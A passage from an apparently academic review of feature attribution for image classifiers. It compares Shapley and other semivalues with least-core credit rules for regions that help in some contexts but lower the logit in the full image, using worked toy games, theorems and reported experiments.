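The pair's positive credit depends on the bonus requiring all four useful players. If any three were enough, the bonus would exist before the pair arrives in one fifth of the orders instead of one fifteenth. Each member of the pair would then lose 60 in one tenth of all orders, so its credit would be 5 − 6 = −1. If any two useful players were enough, its credit would be −7.

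An image classifier rarely needs every patch of an object. Covering one patch of a cat usually leaves enough of it visible to keep the cat logit high, so a distractor can lower that logit in many incomplete images. A single patch of the distractor may also lower the logit less than the whole region does.

Kera and colleagues test a version of the game that relaxes both conditions. The bonus requires half, three quarters or all of the useful players, and each distractor cancels between 25 and 75 per cent of it. Across 60 such games, Shapley values calculated over every coalition were negative for 64 per cent of the distractors. Averaging therefore gave most distractors the correct sign but missed a large minority.

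The losses in the marker experiment are also smaller relative to the gains than in the six-player game, where the pair adds 10 in ordinary contexts and subtracts 50 in the harmful one. Nagarajan and colleagues compared the fifth of the contexts with the lowest cat logits with the fifth that had the highest. For ResNet-50, the marker raised the cat logit by an average of 0.351 in the low group and lowered it by 0.373 in the high group. For a vision transformer, the figures were +0.917 and −1.331. These averages describe clear cases, because they include only pictures in which the sign changed in this way. When gains and losses are as similar in size as the marker's, the average can be positive only if the region helps in a broad range of contexts.

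### Removing one patch at a time

Removing each patch in turn from the complete image measures its full-image effect directly. This takes one classifier run for the complete image and one for each patch, or 50 runs on a 7 by 7 grid. In the six-player game, however, this test also misses the harm, because each member of the pair still adds 5 to the complete game, more than its Shapley value of +3. The harm shows only when both members are removed and the score rises to 100.

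With four harmful patches, the score starts at 50. Removing the first three one at a time lowers it to 47.5, 45 and 42.5, and removing the fourth raises it to 100. An algorithm that removes a patch only if the score rises would never remove the first one.

Single-patch removal works better in the other two versions of the game. If each of four patches cancels a quarter of the bonus, removing one raises the score by 12.5. If all four are needed to cancel it, removing one restores the whole bonus and raises the score by 57.5. Of the three versions, the test fails only in the one where a finer grid increases the region's Shapley credit. Both the failure and the increase occur because the other patches can still cancel the whole bonus when one is missing.

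Testing every combination of patches would solve the problem, but the number of tests grows quickly. A 7 by 7 grid has 1,176 pairs of patches and 211,876 sets of four. But objects usually cover neighbouring patches, and the grid has only 36 two-by-two blocks. Covering each block in turn would reveal a harmful region that fits inside one, provided the block does not also hide much of the useful evidence. A larger region, or one with a second copy elsewhere in the picture, could still go undetected.

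## The least core as a standard of comparison

The least core is a rule for dividing credit without averaging. It places a separate condition on every coalition, including the whole image minus the region in question. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore use it as the standard for judging whether Shapley values give a distractor too much credit.

### Core, ε-core and least core

Let x_i be the credit of player i, and x(S) the total credit of the players in coalition S. With v(∅) set to zero, the credits must add up to v(N), as they do for Shapley values. The shortfall of S is v(S) − x(S), the amount by which its players' total credit falls below its value.

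The core is the set of allocations in which no coalition has a positive shortfall. The idea comes from economics, where partners who could earn more on their own than they receive have a reason to leave. The condition makes sense for images even without that incentive. If a few patches alone produce a cat logit of 9, their credits should add up to at least 9.

In many games, no allocation meets every condition. In the three-patch example, the animal and the corner together reach a logit of 10 and the background alone reaches 5, but the complete picture has only 8 to divide. The ε-core therefore allows every coalition a shortfall of up to ε. The least-core value, ε*, is the smallest ε for which such an allocation exists, and the least core is the set of allocations that achieve it. Maschler, Peleg and Shapley introduced this relaxation in 1979. A linear program, which standard software can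 solve, finds ε* and one such allocation:

$$\min_{x,\;\varepsilon\ge 0}\ \varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad x(N)=v(N),\qquad x(S)\ge v(S)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } S\subseteq N$$

The program has only n + 1 unknowns, but it has a constraint for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions.

In the three-patch example, the background must receive at least 5 − ε, and the animal and the corner together at least 10 − ε. The sum of these minimums can't exceed the total of 8, so 15 − 2ε ≤ 8 and ε is at least 3.5. Credits of 5.5 for the animal, 1.5 for the background and 1 for the corner satisfy all the constraints at ε = 3.5, so ε* is 3.5. At that value, the two minimums add up to exactly 8, so every least-core allocation gives the background exactly 1.5.

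The least core gives the background a credit of 1.5, which is less than its Shapley value of 2. Both values are positive even though the background lowers the logit of the complete picture by 2, so a contextual distractor can have positive credit under both rules.

### Where the complete image enters

The constraints in the program only set minimum credits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, point out that the fixed total turns them into maximum credits as well. If the rest of the image, C, must receive at least v(C) − ε*, the region D can receive at most what remains of v(N). Together with the constraint for D itself, this gives

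$$v(D)-\varepsilon^*\ \le\ x(D)\ \le\ v(N)-v(C)+\varepsilon^*$$

The value v(D) is r₀, the region's effect on a fully masked picture, and v(N) − v(C) is r_m, its full-image effect. The credit of D therefore lies between r₀ − ε* and r_m + ε*. The centre of this interval is the midpoint of r₀ and r_m, and the interval contains at least one number only if

$$\varepsilon^*\ \ge\ \frac{r_0-r_m}{2}$$

If ε* equals this minimum, a region's credit is the midpoint between r₀, its effect on a blank picture, and r_m, its effect in the full image. In the three-patch example, the background has r₀ = 5 and r_m = −2, so its credit is 1.5. The least core credit therefore differs from the full-image effect alone, which lowers the credit, because the effect on a blank picture raises it.

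The inequality also shows that a single region can make the core empty. If D adds more to a blank picture than to the complete one, ε* must be positive, so no allocation gives every coalition at least its value. This cannot happen in a convex game, where a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition it joins grows. Shapley proved in 1971 that every convex game has a nonempty core containing the Shapley value.

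### The harmful pair receives −20

In the six-player game, the four useful players alone are worth 100, the harmful pair alone is worth 10, and all six together are worth 50. The useful players must receive at least 100 − ε and the pair at least 10 − ε, so

$$(100-\varepsilon)+(10-\varepsilon)\le 50,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad \varepsilon\ge 30$$

A shortfall of 30 is achievable. Suppose each useful player receives the amount it adds plus 7.5, and each member of the pair receives −10. A coalition of p useful players and q members of the pair then has a shortfall of 15q − 7.5p, plus 60 if it earns the bonus. The largest shortfalls are 30 for the pair alone and 60 − 30 = 30 for the four useful players. So ε* is 30.

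At ε = 30, the useful players must receive at least 70 and the pair at least −20. These minimums add up to 50, the full amount to be divided, so every least-core allocation gives the useful players exactly 70 and the pair exactly −20. The Shapley values of the pair's two members add up to +6, and the pair's Shapley value is −2 when it is treated as one player.

The pair's full-image effect is −50, but even the least core assigns it only −20, which is less than half of the harm. On their own, the useful players are worth 100 and the pair 10, which is 60 more than the total. The least core splits this excess evenly, so each side receives 30 less than it is worth on its own.

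If the useful players also count as one player, the Shapley value of the pair is −20 as well. With only two players, a region's Shapley value is the midpoint of r₀ and r₁, and its least-core credit is the same midpoint whenever r₀ is larger than r₁. The two rules can disagree about such a region only when the analyst divides the rest of the image into several players.

### The gap theorem

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap, which is a region's semivalue credit minus its least-core credit. The theorem treats D as one player when computing the semivalue and adds up the least-core credits of its patches. It has two premises about the region:

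- D is a γ-contextual distractor, so r_m ≤ −γ.
- D satisfies average marginal monotonicity, so r_j never rises with j.

The third ingredient is the least-core value ε*, which the theorem subtracts from the bound. For the Shapley value, the result is

$$\phi_D-x(D)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{k=1}^{m}k\,(r_{k-1}-r_k)\;-\;\varepsilon^*\qquad\text{for every least-core allocation } x$$

The sum equals φ_D − r_m. For other semivalues, the total weight on contexts smaller than k replaces k/(m + 1).

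The proof takes two steps. The constraint for C gives x(D) ≤ r_m + ε*, as shown above. Subtracting both sides from the Shapley credit gives

$$\phi_D-x(D)\ \ge\ \phi_D-r_m-\varepsilon^*$$

which is the same bound. Only one of the 2ⁿ constraints is necessary, the one for the complete image without the region. Because every least-core allocation satisfies it, the bound doesn't depend on which allocation the analyst picks.

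In the six-player game, when the pair is treated as one player, its Shapley credit is −2, its full-image effect is −50 and ε* is 30. The theorem guarantees a gap of at least −2 + 50 − 30 = 18. The actual gap is −2 − (−20) = 18, which equals the bound. Summing the two members' Shapley values gives a gap of 26, but the theorem does not cover such sums.

The inequality itself needs neither premise about the region. Monotonicity makes every term of the sum non-negative and gives a condition that is easier to check. If the region still adds more than β on average at some size k below m, a gap of at least δ is certain when

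$$\frac{m-k}{m+1}\ \le\ 1-\frac{\varepsilon^*+\delta}{\beta+\gamma}$$

The left side is the share of the Shapley weight on contexts larger than k. In the six-player game, the pair still adds 10 when three useful players are present, so k is 3 and the share is 1/5. With γ = 50 and β just below 10, the condition guarantees a gap of almost 18.

Harm in the complete image enters only through γ, so a positive gap can occur without any harm. Suppose the bonus in the six-player game is 8 instead of 60. The pair then raises the complete score from 48 to 50, so it isn't a contextual distractor. Its credit as one player is (4 × 10 + 2)/5 = 8.4. The least-core value is 4, and every least-core allocation gives the pair 6. The gap is still 2.4 because the pair's contribution falls from 10 to 2 at the last step. A gap between the two rules is therefore evidence that the pair becomes less useful, but isn't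 enough to suggest that it does harm.

### How strong the guarantee is

The following test is not in the paper. It combines the theorem with the minimum for ε* derived above. Since ε* is at least (r₀ − r_m)/2, the guaranteed gap can't be larger than

$$\phi_D-r_m-\frac{r_0-r_m}{2}\;=\;\phi_D-\frac{r_0+r_m}{2}$$

The theorem can therefore guarantee a positive gap only if the mean of all the r_j lies above the midpoint of the first and last values. This requires the region to stay useful for most context sizes and lose its usefulness only when the context is large. If r_j falls in a straight line, the mean equals the midpoint and the theorem guarantees no gap. It may guarantee little or no gap for the nearly linear decline that Nagarajan and colleagues report, if that decline also holds for context size.

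In four invented example games, D counts as one player alongside four other patches that add 10 each. D's effect depends only on how many of the other patches are visible, and its Shapley credit is always 1.

| Course of D's effect | r₀ to r₄ | ε* | Least-core credit of D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| early drop | 9, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 5 | 4 | −3 |
| straight line | 3, 2, 1, 0, −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| late drop, shared loss | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, −5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
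| late drop, lost bonus | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, −5 | 3.75 | −1.25 | 2.25 |

D is a contextual distractor with a monotone decline in all four games, so it meets both premises about the region. But in the first game, the least core gives D more credit than the Shapley value. D is useful only in an otherwise blank picture, a case to which the Shapley value gives a weight of one fifth. The least core instead gives D the midpoint of 9 and −1.

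The last two games differ only in how the loss arises. In the third, the score drops by 7.5 when all five players are visible, and removing any one of them restores it. The least core then divides the loss equally, as the Shapley value does. In the fourth, the score rises by 7.5 when the other four patches are all visible without D. Every marginal contribution of D is the same in both games, so every semivalue gives D the same credit in both. The least core can give D different credit because its constraints also cover the coalitions that contain D and only some of the other patches. In the third game, those coalitions have high values and raise ε* to 6.

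The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a gap can exist even when the theorem doesn't guarantee one. For example, suppose the six-player game gains four pairs of duplicate patches, and each pair adds 10 as soon as one of its members is visible. Each pair raises ε* by 5, because either member alone adds 10 but both together also add only 10. The new ε* is 50, and the guaranteed gap for the harmful pair falls from 18 to −2 + 50 − 50 = −2. One least-core allocation still gives the harmful pair −20, which leaves the gap at 18. But others give it anything from −40 to 0, and at 0 the Shapley credit of −2 is lower than the least-core credit.

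Photographs contain a lot of duplicate evidence, such as many patches of the same fur, so the least-core value ε* of a real photograph is likely to be large for reasons unrelated to the distractor. A large ε* weakens the guarantee and can leave the distractor's credit undetermined.

### Choosing one allocation

A heatmap needs one number for each patch, but the least core usually contains many allocations. In the six-player game, it fixes the pair's total at −20 but not how the two members split it. Each member alone is worth 5, so it must receive at least 5 − 30 = −25. One member can therefore receive −25 and the other +5.

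A selector is a rule that picks one allocation. Kera and colleagues compare several selectors on this game:

| Player | Shapley | Solver's first answer | Minimum norm | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| useful 1 (adds 6) | 7 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| useful 2 (adds 8) | 9 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| useful 3 (adds 12) | 13 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| useful 4 (adds 14) | 15 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| pair, first member | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
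| pair, second member | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 |
| Largest shortfall | 56 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The solver first returns a vertex, or corner point, of the set of solutions, and which vertex it returns depends on the software and its settings. Here, it gives two identical distractors credits of 5 and −25, and gives one useful player more than half of the useful players' total. On a heatmap, one distractor would look helpful only because of which vertex the solver returned.

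The minimum-norm selector picks the allocation with the smallest sum of squared credits. Nagarajan and colleagues use it for natural photographs and call it the egalitarian least core. Li and colleagues prove that it satisfies efficiency and symmetry. They also prove that a player that never lowers any coalition's value can't receive negative credit, and one that never raises it can't receive positive credit. Linearity is the only one of the four Shapley axioms that the selector doesn't satisfy.

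Minimising squares also evens out credits that should differ. In the six-player game, the useful players add between 6 and 14, but each receives 17.5. The same happens in the three-patch example, where the least core fixes only the background's credit and the corner can receive anything from 0 to 2. The minimum-norm selector gives the corner 2 and the animal 4.5. The corner's full-image effect is −1 and its Shapley value is 0, so the least core with minimum norm gives this distractor more credit than the Shapley value does.

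The nucleolus extends the least core. It minimises the largest shortfall, then the second largest without making the largest worse, and so on until only one allocation is left. In the six-player game, the first step fixes the totals at 70 for the four useful players and −20 for the harmful pair. The next largest shortfalls belong to coalitions of the harmful pair and one useful player. Minimising these gives each useful player the same amount on top of what it adds, which is 30 divided by 4, or 7.5. The last step divides the −20 equally, because any other split would leave one member of the pair with a larger shortfall. The result keeps the order of the useful players. Strictly speaking, Kera and colleagues use the prenucleolus, which allows a player to receive less than it is worth alone. Otherwise, neither distractor could have negative credit.

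### The entropic least core

Computing the nucleolus requires a series of linear programs, each with a constraint for every coalition. Kera and colleagues propose the entropic least core as a faster approximation. It replaces the largest shortfall with a smooth function of all of them:

$$\varepsilon_\eta(x)=\eta\,\log\sum_{S}\exp\!\left(\frac{v(S)-x(S)}{\eta}\right)$$

The sum covers all coalitions except the empty and the complete one. When the temperature η is small, the coalition with the largest shortfall dominates the sum. The function is never below the largest shortfall and exceeds it by at most η log M, where M is the number of coalitions in the sum. For 14 players and a temperature of 0.002, this excess is at most 0.02.

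For every positive temperature, exactly one allocation minimises this function, and it approaches the nucleolus as the temperature goes to zero. A simple algorithm finds this allocation, starting from equal credits. At each step, it weights each coalition by the exponential of its shortfall divided by the temperature η. It then raises the credit of players that appear often in heavily weighted coalitions and lowers the credit of the others, keeping the total fixed. The researchers run the algorithm at nine temperatures from 1 down to 0.002, starting each later run from the previous result. In the six-player game, the outcome matches the nucleolus to the one decimal place they report.

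The method is much faster than computing the nucleolus exactly. In games with 16 players, it took 5.4 seconds on average, while the exact procedure took about 36 minutes. The 36-minute average excludes the half of the exact runs that had not finished after an hour.

But every step still goes through every coalition. With 24 players, the calculation took 214 seconds on a graphics processor. A 7 by 7 grid has about 34 million (2²⁵) times as many coalitions, so nobody can compute its least core exactly by listing them. The alternative is to search for the coalition with the largest shortfall without listing them all, but Nagarajan and colleagues concede that an efficient way to do this may be hard to find.

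### Sampling the constraints

For images, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the linear program with a random sample of coalitions. Each patch is in a sampled coalition with probability one half, and the sample always includes the empty and complete images. The marker experiment uses 6,400 such coalitions on a grid of 64 patches.

This sample almost certainly omits the constraint the theorem depends on, because the chance that 6,400 random coalitions include the complete image without the marker is less than one in a quadrillion. Nearly all the sampled coalitions contain about half of the patches, so the program compares half-visible images. It may still give a distractor low credit if the harm already appears in those images, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Adding the constraint would take only one more run of the classifier, provided the analyst already knows which region to test.

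Kera and colleagues measure the effect of sampling in their 60 relaxed versions of the six-player game. Each game has either 10 players (6 useful, 2 distractors and 2 with no effect) or 14 players (8 useful, 3 distractors and 3 with no effect). These games are small enough to compute with all coalitions and then again with a random tenth of them.

The score is average precision. To compute it for distractors, one ranks the players from lowest credit to highest, calculates the share of distractors among the players up to and including each distractor, and averages these shares. A score of 1 means all the distractors come first. If there are two distractors, ranked first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. A random ranking would score about 0.36 on average in games of these sizes. The score for useful players works the same way, starting from the highest credit.

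| Method | Distractors, all coalitions | Distractors, 10% sample | Useful players, all coalitions | Useful players, 10% sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.794 | 0.546 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Least core, solver's first answer | 0.826 | 0.824 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| Least core, minimum norm | 1.000 | 0.879 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Entropic least core | 1.000 | 0.860 | 1.000 | 0.983 |

When computed from all coalitions, the least core identifies every distractor if a selector picks the allocation, but does little better than the Shapley value without one. When only a tenth of the coalitions are used, scores for the minimum-norm and entropic least core fall by more than 0.1 on distractors but hardly fall on useful players.

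The low Shapley score of 0.546 calls for some caution. To give all methods the same data, Kera and colleagues estimate Shapley values from the random coalitions used for the other methods, rather than from random orders of arrival, the usual approach for images. They note that the comparison applies only to this estimator.

The games also use the broader definition of a distractor. In the games with three distractors, neither of the two milder ones lowers the complete score on its own, because the other distractors already cancel the whole bonus. Only the most harmful one is a contextual distractor by the full-image criterion. Each rule's score therefore measures how well it finds players that are harmful in some contexts.

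Finding the distractors is also different from ranking them by harm. In a second set of 60 games with equal numbers of useful players and distractors, exact Shapley values ordered every pair of distractors correctly. The entropic least core ordered 63 per cent of the pairs correctly, and the minimum norm ordered none, because it gave the distractors equal credit. However, the Shapley values had the wrong sign for most of the distractors, with only 21 per cent negative.

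Sampling does the most damage when distractors do harm in only a few coalitions. In another test, Kera and colleagues used games with 12 useful players and 2 distractors, in which the bonus requires all 12 and either distractor cancels it. With all coalitions, the minimum-norm selector found both distractors every time. With a 10 per cent sample, its average precision was 0.112, close to the lowest possible value of 0.110.

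This happens because only one coalition in these games earns the bonus, and a 10 per cent sample misses it nine times out of ten. In all the other coalitions, each distractor adds 1.2, while a useful player adds 1 on average. Without that one coalition, the distractors look like two of the best players, and no rule for dividing credit could identify them as distractors from the remaining data.

A sample of 6,400 coalitions from a 64-patch image covers far less than 10 per cent of all coalitions, but the number of coalitions in which the distractor lowers the logit matters more than the fraction sampled. A few thousand random coalitions will contain many examples if this happens whenever roughly half of the object is visible, but practically none if it happens only when the object is almost complete.

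## How the weight on context size changes the credit

Weighting the context sizes unequally changes a region's credit. If enough of the weight is on nearly complete images, a contextual distractor's credit becomes negative.

### Families of weights

A semivalue is any weighted average of r₀ to r_m, the region's mean effects at each context size:

$$\phi_D^w=\sum_{j=0}^{m}w_j\,r_j,\qquad w_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=0}^{m}w_j=1$$

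The Shapley value sets every weight to 1/(m + 1). Two families of semivalues contain adjustable parameters:

- The p-weighted Banzhaf value includes each patch outside the region independently with probability p. The context sizes then follow a binomial distribution and cluster around pm. The ordinary Banzhaf value has p = 0.5.
- A Beta-Shapley value with parameters a and b first draws p at random from a beta distribution with mean b/(a + b), then includes each patch with that probability. Its context sizes are more spread out. When a and b are both 1, all values of p are equally likely and the result is the Shapley value.

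If all the weight is on size m, the credit is the full-image effect, v(N) − v(C). The table shows the weight on the complete image when 60 patches lie outside the region.

| Weights | Average share of the other patches visible | Weight on the complete image |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-Shapley (4, 1) | 20% | 1 in 635,000 |
| Shapley | 50% | 1 in 61 |
| Banzhaf, p = 0.5 | 50% | about 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| Banzhaf, p = 0.8 | 80% | 1 in 650,000 |
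| Beta-Shapley (1, 4) | 80% | 1 in 16 |
| Full-image effect | 100% | 1 |

Even at p = 0.8, a weighted Banzhaf value puts almost no weight on the complete image, so it reflects harm only if that harm already appears when about a fifth of the patches are missing.

### Why larger contexts lower the credit

Nagarajan and colleagues prove that moving weight to larger contexts can't raise the region's credit if r_j never rises with j, a condition called average marginal monotonicity. Here, moving weight to larger contexts means that the new weights put at least as much total weight as the old ones on contexts of size k or more, for every k.

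The proof uses the same sum over drops in r_j as the gap theorem, but with general weights:

$$\phi_D^w=r_m+\sum_{k=1}^{m}(r_{k-1}-r_k)\,(w_0+\dots+w_{k-1})$$

Each drop counts in proportion to the weight on the contexts before it. When weight moves to larger contexts, the weight before each drop falls or stays the same. Because no drop is negative, no term can grow. The lemma is about the gap, but a region's least-core credit doesn't depend on the weights, so it cancels out.

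In the six-player game, the harmful pair, counted as one player, adds 10 at context sizes 0 to 3 and subtracts 50 at size 4. Its credit is therefore 10 − 60w₄, where w₄ is the weight on size 4. This is −2 for the Shapley value, −20 for Beta-Shapley (1, 4) and −50 for the full-image effect.

The lemma does not determine whether a region's Shapley value is higher than its ordinary Banzhaf value, because the Shapley value puts more weight on both the smallest and the largest contexts. The harmful pair's Banzhaf credit of 6.25 is higher than its Shapley credit. But a region with effects of 9, −1, −1, −1 and −1 has a Shapley credit of 1 and a Banzhaf credit of about −0.4.

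The lemma can fail without monotonicity. A single member of the harmful pair has mean effects of 5, 5, 5, 5, −7 and 5, ordered from the smallest context to the largest. Its credit is 3 under the Shapley value and falls to 1.7 under Beta-Shapley (1, 4), but it rises to 5 if all the weight is on the complete image. Giving more weight to large contexts can therefore increase the credit of a distractor whose patches count separately.

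### The sweep on marker images

Nagarajan and colleagues vary the weights on context size, using 100 cat pictures per network from their red-marker experiment. They treat the marker as one player and estimate its credit under each weighting from 3,200 sampled contexts per image. They then subtract the marker's least-core credit, which stays fixed as the weights change. The table lists the mean differences in logit units.

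| Weights | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf, p = 0.2 | 0.457 | 1.742 |
| Banzhaf, p = 0.35 | 0.243 | 1.208 |
| Banzhaf, p = 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.610 |
| Banzhaf, p = 0.65 | −0.030 | 0.132 |
| Banzhaf, p = 0.8 | −0.145 | −0.093 |
| Beta-Shapley (4, 1) | 0.479 | 1.331 |
| Shapley | 0.138 | 0.703 |
| Beta-Shapley (1, 4) | −0.171 | 0.069 |

The gap falls in both families when more weight goes to larger contexts, as the lemma predicts. The weights determine the sign of the gap as well as its size. At p = 0.8 the gap is negative for both networks, which means the semivalue gives the marker less credit than the least core does.

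The sweep does not compare the marker with an ordinary region. Credit for a patch of fur should also fall as more of the cat appears and the patch becomes redundant, so the downward trend alone is not evidence that the marker is a distractor.

The figures allow a rough check, which the paper does not make, of whether the decline has the shape its gap theorem requires. That shape is a late drop, with a mean effect above the midpoint of r₀ and r_m. The credit at a given p mostly reflects contexts of about pm patches, so the five Banzhaf rows give a smoothed version of r_j. For ResNet-50, the midpoint of the first and last of these rows is 0.156, but the gap at p = 0.5 is 0.091. For the transformer, the corresponding values are 0.825 and 0.610. Between p = 0.2 and p = 0.8, the marker loses more of its effect in the first half than in the second, which is the opposite of what the theorem requires.

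The Banzhaf rows don't cover nearly blank or nearly complete images, but the Beta-Shapley rows give some information about them. A Beta-Shapley value is an average of weighted Banzhaf values, and for (4, 1), 59 per cent of the weight lies on p below 0.2. If the transformer's credit never rose with p, its gap would be at least 1.742 throughout that range and the (4, 1) average would be at least about 1.38, but the reported value is 1.331. Unless sampling error explains the difference, the marker helps less in a nearly blank image than in one with a fifth of its patches visible, which mildly violates monotonicity. A smaller r₀ also lowers the midpoint, so the theorem might still guarantee part of the transformer's gap.

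This check has other limits. The gaps are means over 100 images, but the theorem applies to individual images, so some of them may have the late drop it requires. The least-core credits also come from sampled constraints. An error in these credits would shift all of a network's gaps by the same amount, moving the point where the gap reaches zero without changing the shape.

### Evidence that large contexts miss

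Putting all the weight on the complete image would remove the excess credit, but it would also hide evidence that appears in the image more than once. Suppose four patches show a zebra's coat. The first two to become visible add 5 each to the zebra logit, and the other two add nothing. A patch of grass adds 1 in every context. Removing any one coat patch from the complete image leaves the logit unchanged, so each coat patch would get zero credit, while the grass would get 1.

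| Weights | Each coat patch | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 2.5 | 1 |
| Banzhaf, p = 0.8 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Full-image effect | 0 | 1 |

The coat raises the logit by 10 and the grass by 1, yet both weightings that favour large contexts rank the grass above every patch of the coat.

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) makes the same objection to removing one part of a language model at a time, because two parts that do the same critical job would both receive zero credit. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language-model agents working in a team also receive zero credit when every agent has a duplicate.

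Nagarajan and colleagues accept this objection to their own remedy. They warn that weighting large contexts heavily can obscure a feature's real support for a class, just as weighting small ones heavily can obscure its harm. They see the least core as a way to avoid choosing between the two, since it does not weight contexts by size.

Zero can be the right or wrong credit for a redundant patch, depending on what the heatmap is for. *MinShap* (2026) separates attribution, which measures how much a feature contributes to a prediction, from feature selection, which determines whether a feature can be dropped when all the others are available. For selection, zero is the right answer and a positive Shapley value is misleading. Full-image effects are therefore enough for choosing a single patch to remove from a photograph, but working out what the network recognises also requires effects in smaller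 contexts.

Favouring large contexts also worked poorly for choosing training examples. In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026), the semivalues Beta-Shapley (1, 4) and (1, 16), which favour large sets, tended to do worse than the Shapley value however many examples the researchers kept. The paper's explanation is that one example hardly changes a model trained on many others, and that its effect there may vary more. Weights that favour small sets worked well only when the researchers kept few examples.

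### Learning the weights

*WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) chooses the weights from data. The user specifies a measure of how good an explanation is, and the method picks the candidate semivalue that scores best on it. Kwon and Zou use 13 candidates, including the Shapley value, the full-context effect (the counterpart of the full-image effect) and the effect of a feature on its own.

Their measure reveals the features one at a time, in order of the size of their credit, largest first, and adds up the differences between the model's prediction at each step and its original prediction. In a simulated linear model with 100 correlated features, this total error was 1.65 for the Shapley value, 1.49 for the full-context effect and 0.77 for WeightedSHAP. The full-context effect was more informative than the uniform average over context sizes, but a mixture of sizes was better than either.

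Kwon and Zou also found that the full-context effect was the hardest to estimate. It involves only one context, so the error comes from the second model they trained to predict the output when features are missing. In an image game with a fixed baseline colour, two runs of the classifier give the full-image effect exactly. The remaining reason not to rely on that effect alone is that it can give too little credit to regions with redundant information.

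WeightedSHAP can't do worse than the Shapley value on the measure it optimises, because the Shapley value is one of its candidates. It also recovered predictions from fewer features on eight tabular datasets. There is much less evidence on images. Kwon and Zou show only a few handwritten digits, selected because the two methods differed strongly on them. In one example, WeightedSHAP highlights the last stroke of a 9, which distinguishes it from a 0, but the Shapley value does not.

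Their measure is also unsuitable for finding distractors because it ignores the signs of the credits. A region with a credit of −3 has the same rank as one with +3, so weights that give a distractor the wrong sign can still score well.

Later work has made weighted credits faster to compute. In *FW-Shapley*, Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian (2025) train a neural network to predict Beta-Shapley credits directly from an image, and they consider weights that favour large contexts appropriate for images. They test the credits by revealing pixels in order of credit and tracking the classifier's accuracy. On two collections of small images, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, their method scored 27 per cent higher on average than FastSHAP, a similar network that predicts Shapley values. This is better evidence for images than the selected digits, but the test again rewards finding helpful pixels and doesn't check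 whether harmful ones have negative credit.

No set of weights has proved best in general. Li and colleagues compared ten Beta-Shapley weightings with the minimum-norm least core, using decision-tree models on 12 tabular datasets. They added features in order of credit and measured how quickly the score rose. The best of the ten weightings beat the least core on six datasets and lost on the other six.

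Li, Yu and Low (2026) prove in *TreeGrad-Ranker* that some comparisons between sets of features stay unreliable whatever weights are chosen. They measure a set by how much higher the score is when only that set is visible than when only the remaining features are. With more than three features, any linear attribution rule, including every semivalue, has two sets that its credits can't reliably compare on this measure. The rule reduces 2ⁿ scores to n credits, so very different games can produce the same credits. The researchers therefore use a nonlinear method that optimises the ranking directly, though so far only for decision trees. Their result describes a worst case and doesn't show how often a photograph comes close to it.

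### Credits that no longer add up

The Shapley value is the only semivalue that satisfies efficiency, so with any other weights the credits are not guaranteed to add up to a fixed total. The three-patch example shows how much their sum can differ from the picture's logit of 8.

| Weights | Animal | Background | Corner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf, p = 0.2 | 7.48 | 4.08 | 0.28 | 11.84 |
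| Shapley | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Banzhaf, p = 0.5 | 6.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 8.75 |
| Banzhaf, p = 0.8 | 4.48 | −0.12 | −0.32 | 4.04 |
| Full-image effect | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

At p = 0.8, both distractors have negative credit, but the credits account for only about half of the logit.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. For explaining models, *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) calls efficiency the critical property because it ties the credits to the prediction, and sees little justification for the other Shapley axioms. Kwon and Zou in effect reply that a ranking doesn't need a fixed total, since multiplying all credits by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes that Banzhaf values often rank features much as Shapley values do. The order of the patches in the table is also the same in every row except the last.

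Losing efficiency therefore does little harm to patch rankings. It matters more for the gap, which subtracts one rule's credit from another's in logit units. Least-core credits have a fixed total, while the weighted credits in the marker sweep can have a different total for each p. When the marker's credit falls, the credits of the cat's own patches may be falling too, and the reported gaps don't show whether the drop is limited to the marker.

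Rescaling the credits to the correct total is unreliable. In the three-patch example, it works at p = 0.8, where roughly doubling every credit gives a sum of 8 and leaves the signs unchanged. But the full-image effects sum to 0, so no factor can bring their total to 8. If the sum were negative, rescaling would reverse every sign on the heatmap.

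## How often the over-credit has been measured

Two experiments on images compare a contextual distractor's Shapley credit with its least-core credit, one using an artificial marker and the other using regions of natural photographs. Nagarajan and colleagues ran both, and Kera and colleagues repeated the marker experiment with some changes. In the abstract of their earlier workshop paper, Nagarajan and colleagues mention only one image-classification task, and they added the natural photographs later.

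### The marker experiment

In the experiment with dogs, cats and birds described earlier, a red marker is a cue for "dog" and can act as a distractor on a cat. Nagarajan and colleagues ran it with two networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on an 8 by 8 grid.

For each network, the researchers kept only 100 cat pictures that the network labelled correctly and in which the marker showed a sign reversal. To test each picture for a reversal, they drew 2,000 random contexts, each containing about half of the patches outside the marker, and added the full context without the marker. A picture qualified if the marker raised the cat logit on average in the fifth of the contexts with the lowest logits and lowered it in the fifth with the highest.

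The researchers estimated Shapley and Banzhaf credits from 100 marginal contributions per patch, and least-core credits from 6,400 random coalitions. The table gives the mean credit, in logit units, of patches at least 40 per cent covered by the marker. Only 74 of the ResNet-50 pictures and 80 of the transformer's pictures contribute to these means, presumably because the marker in the others straddles the grid lines and covers less than 40 per cent of each patch.

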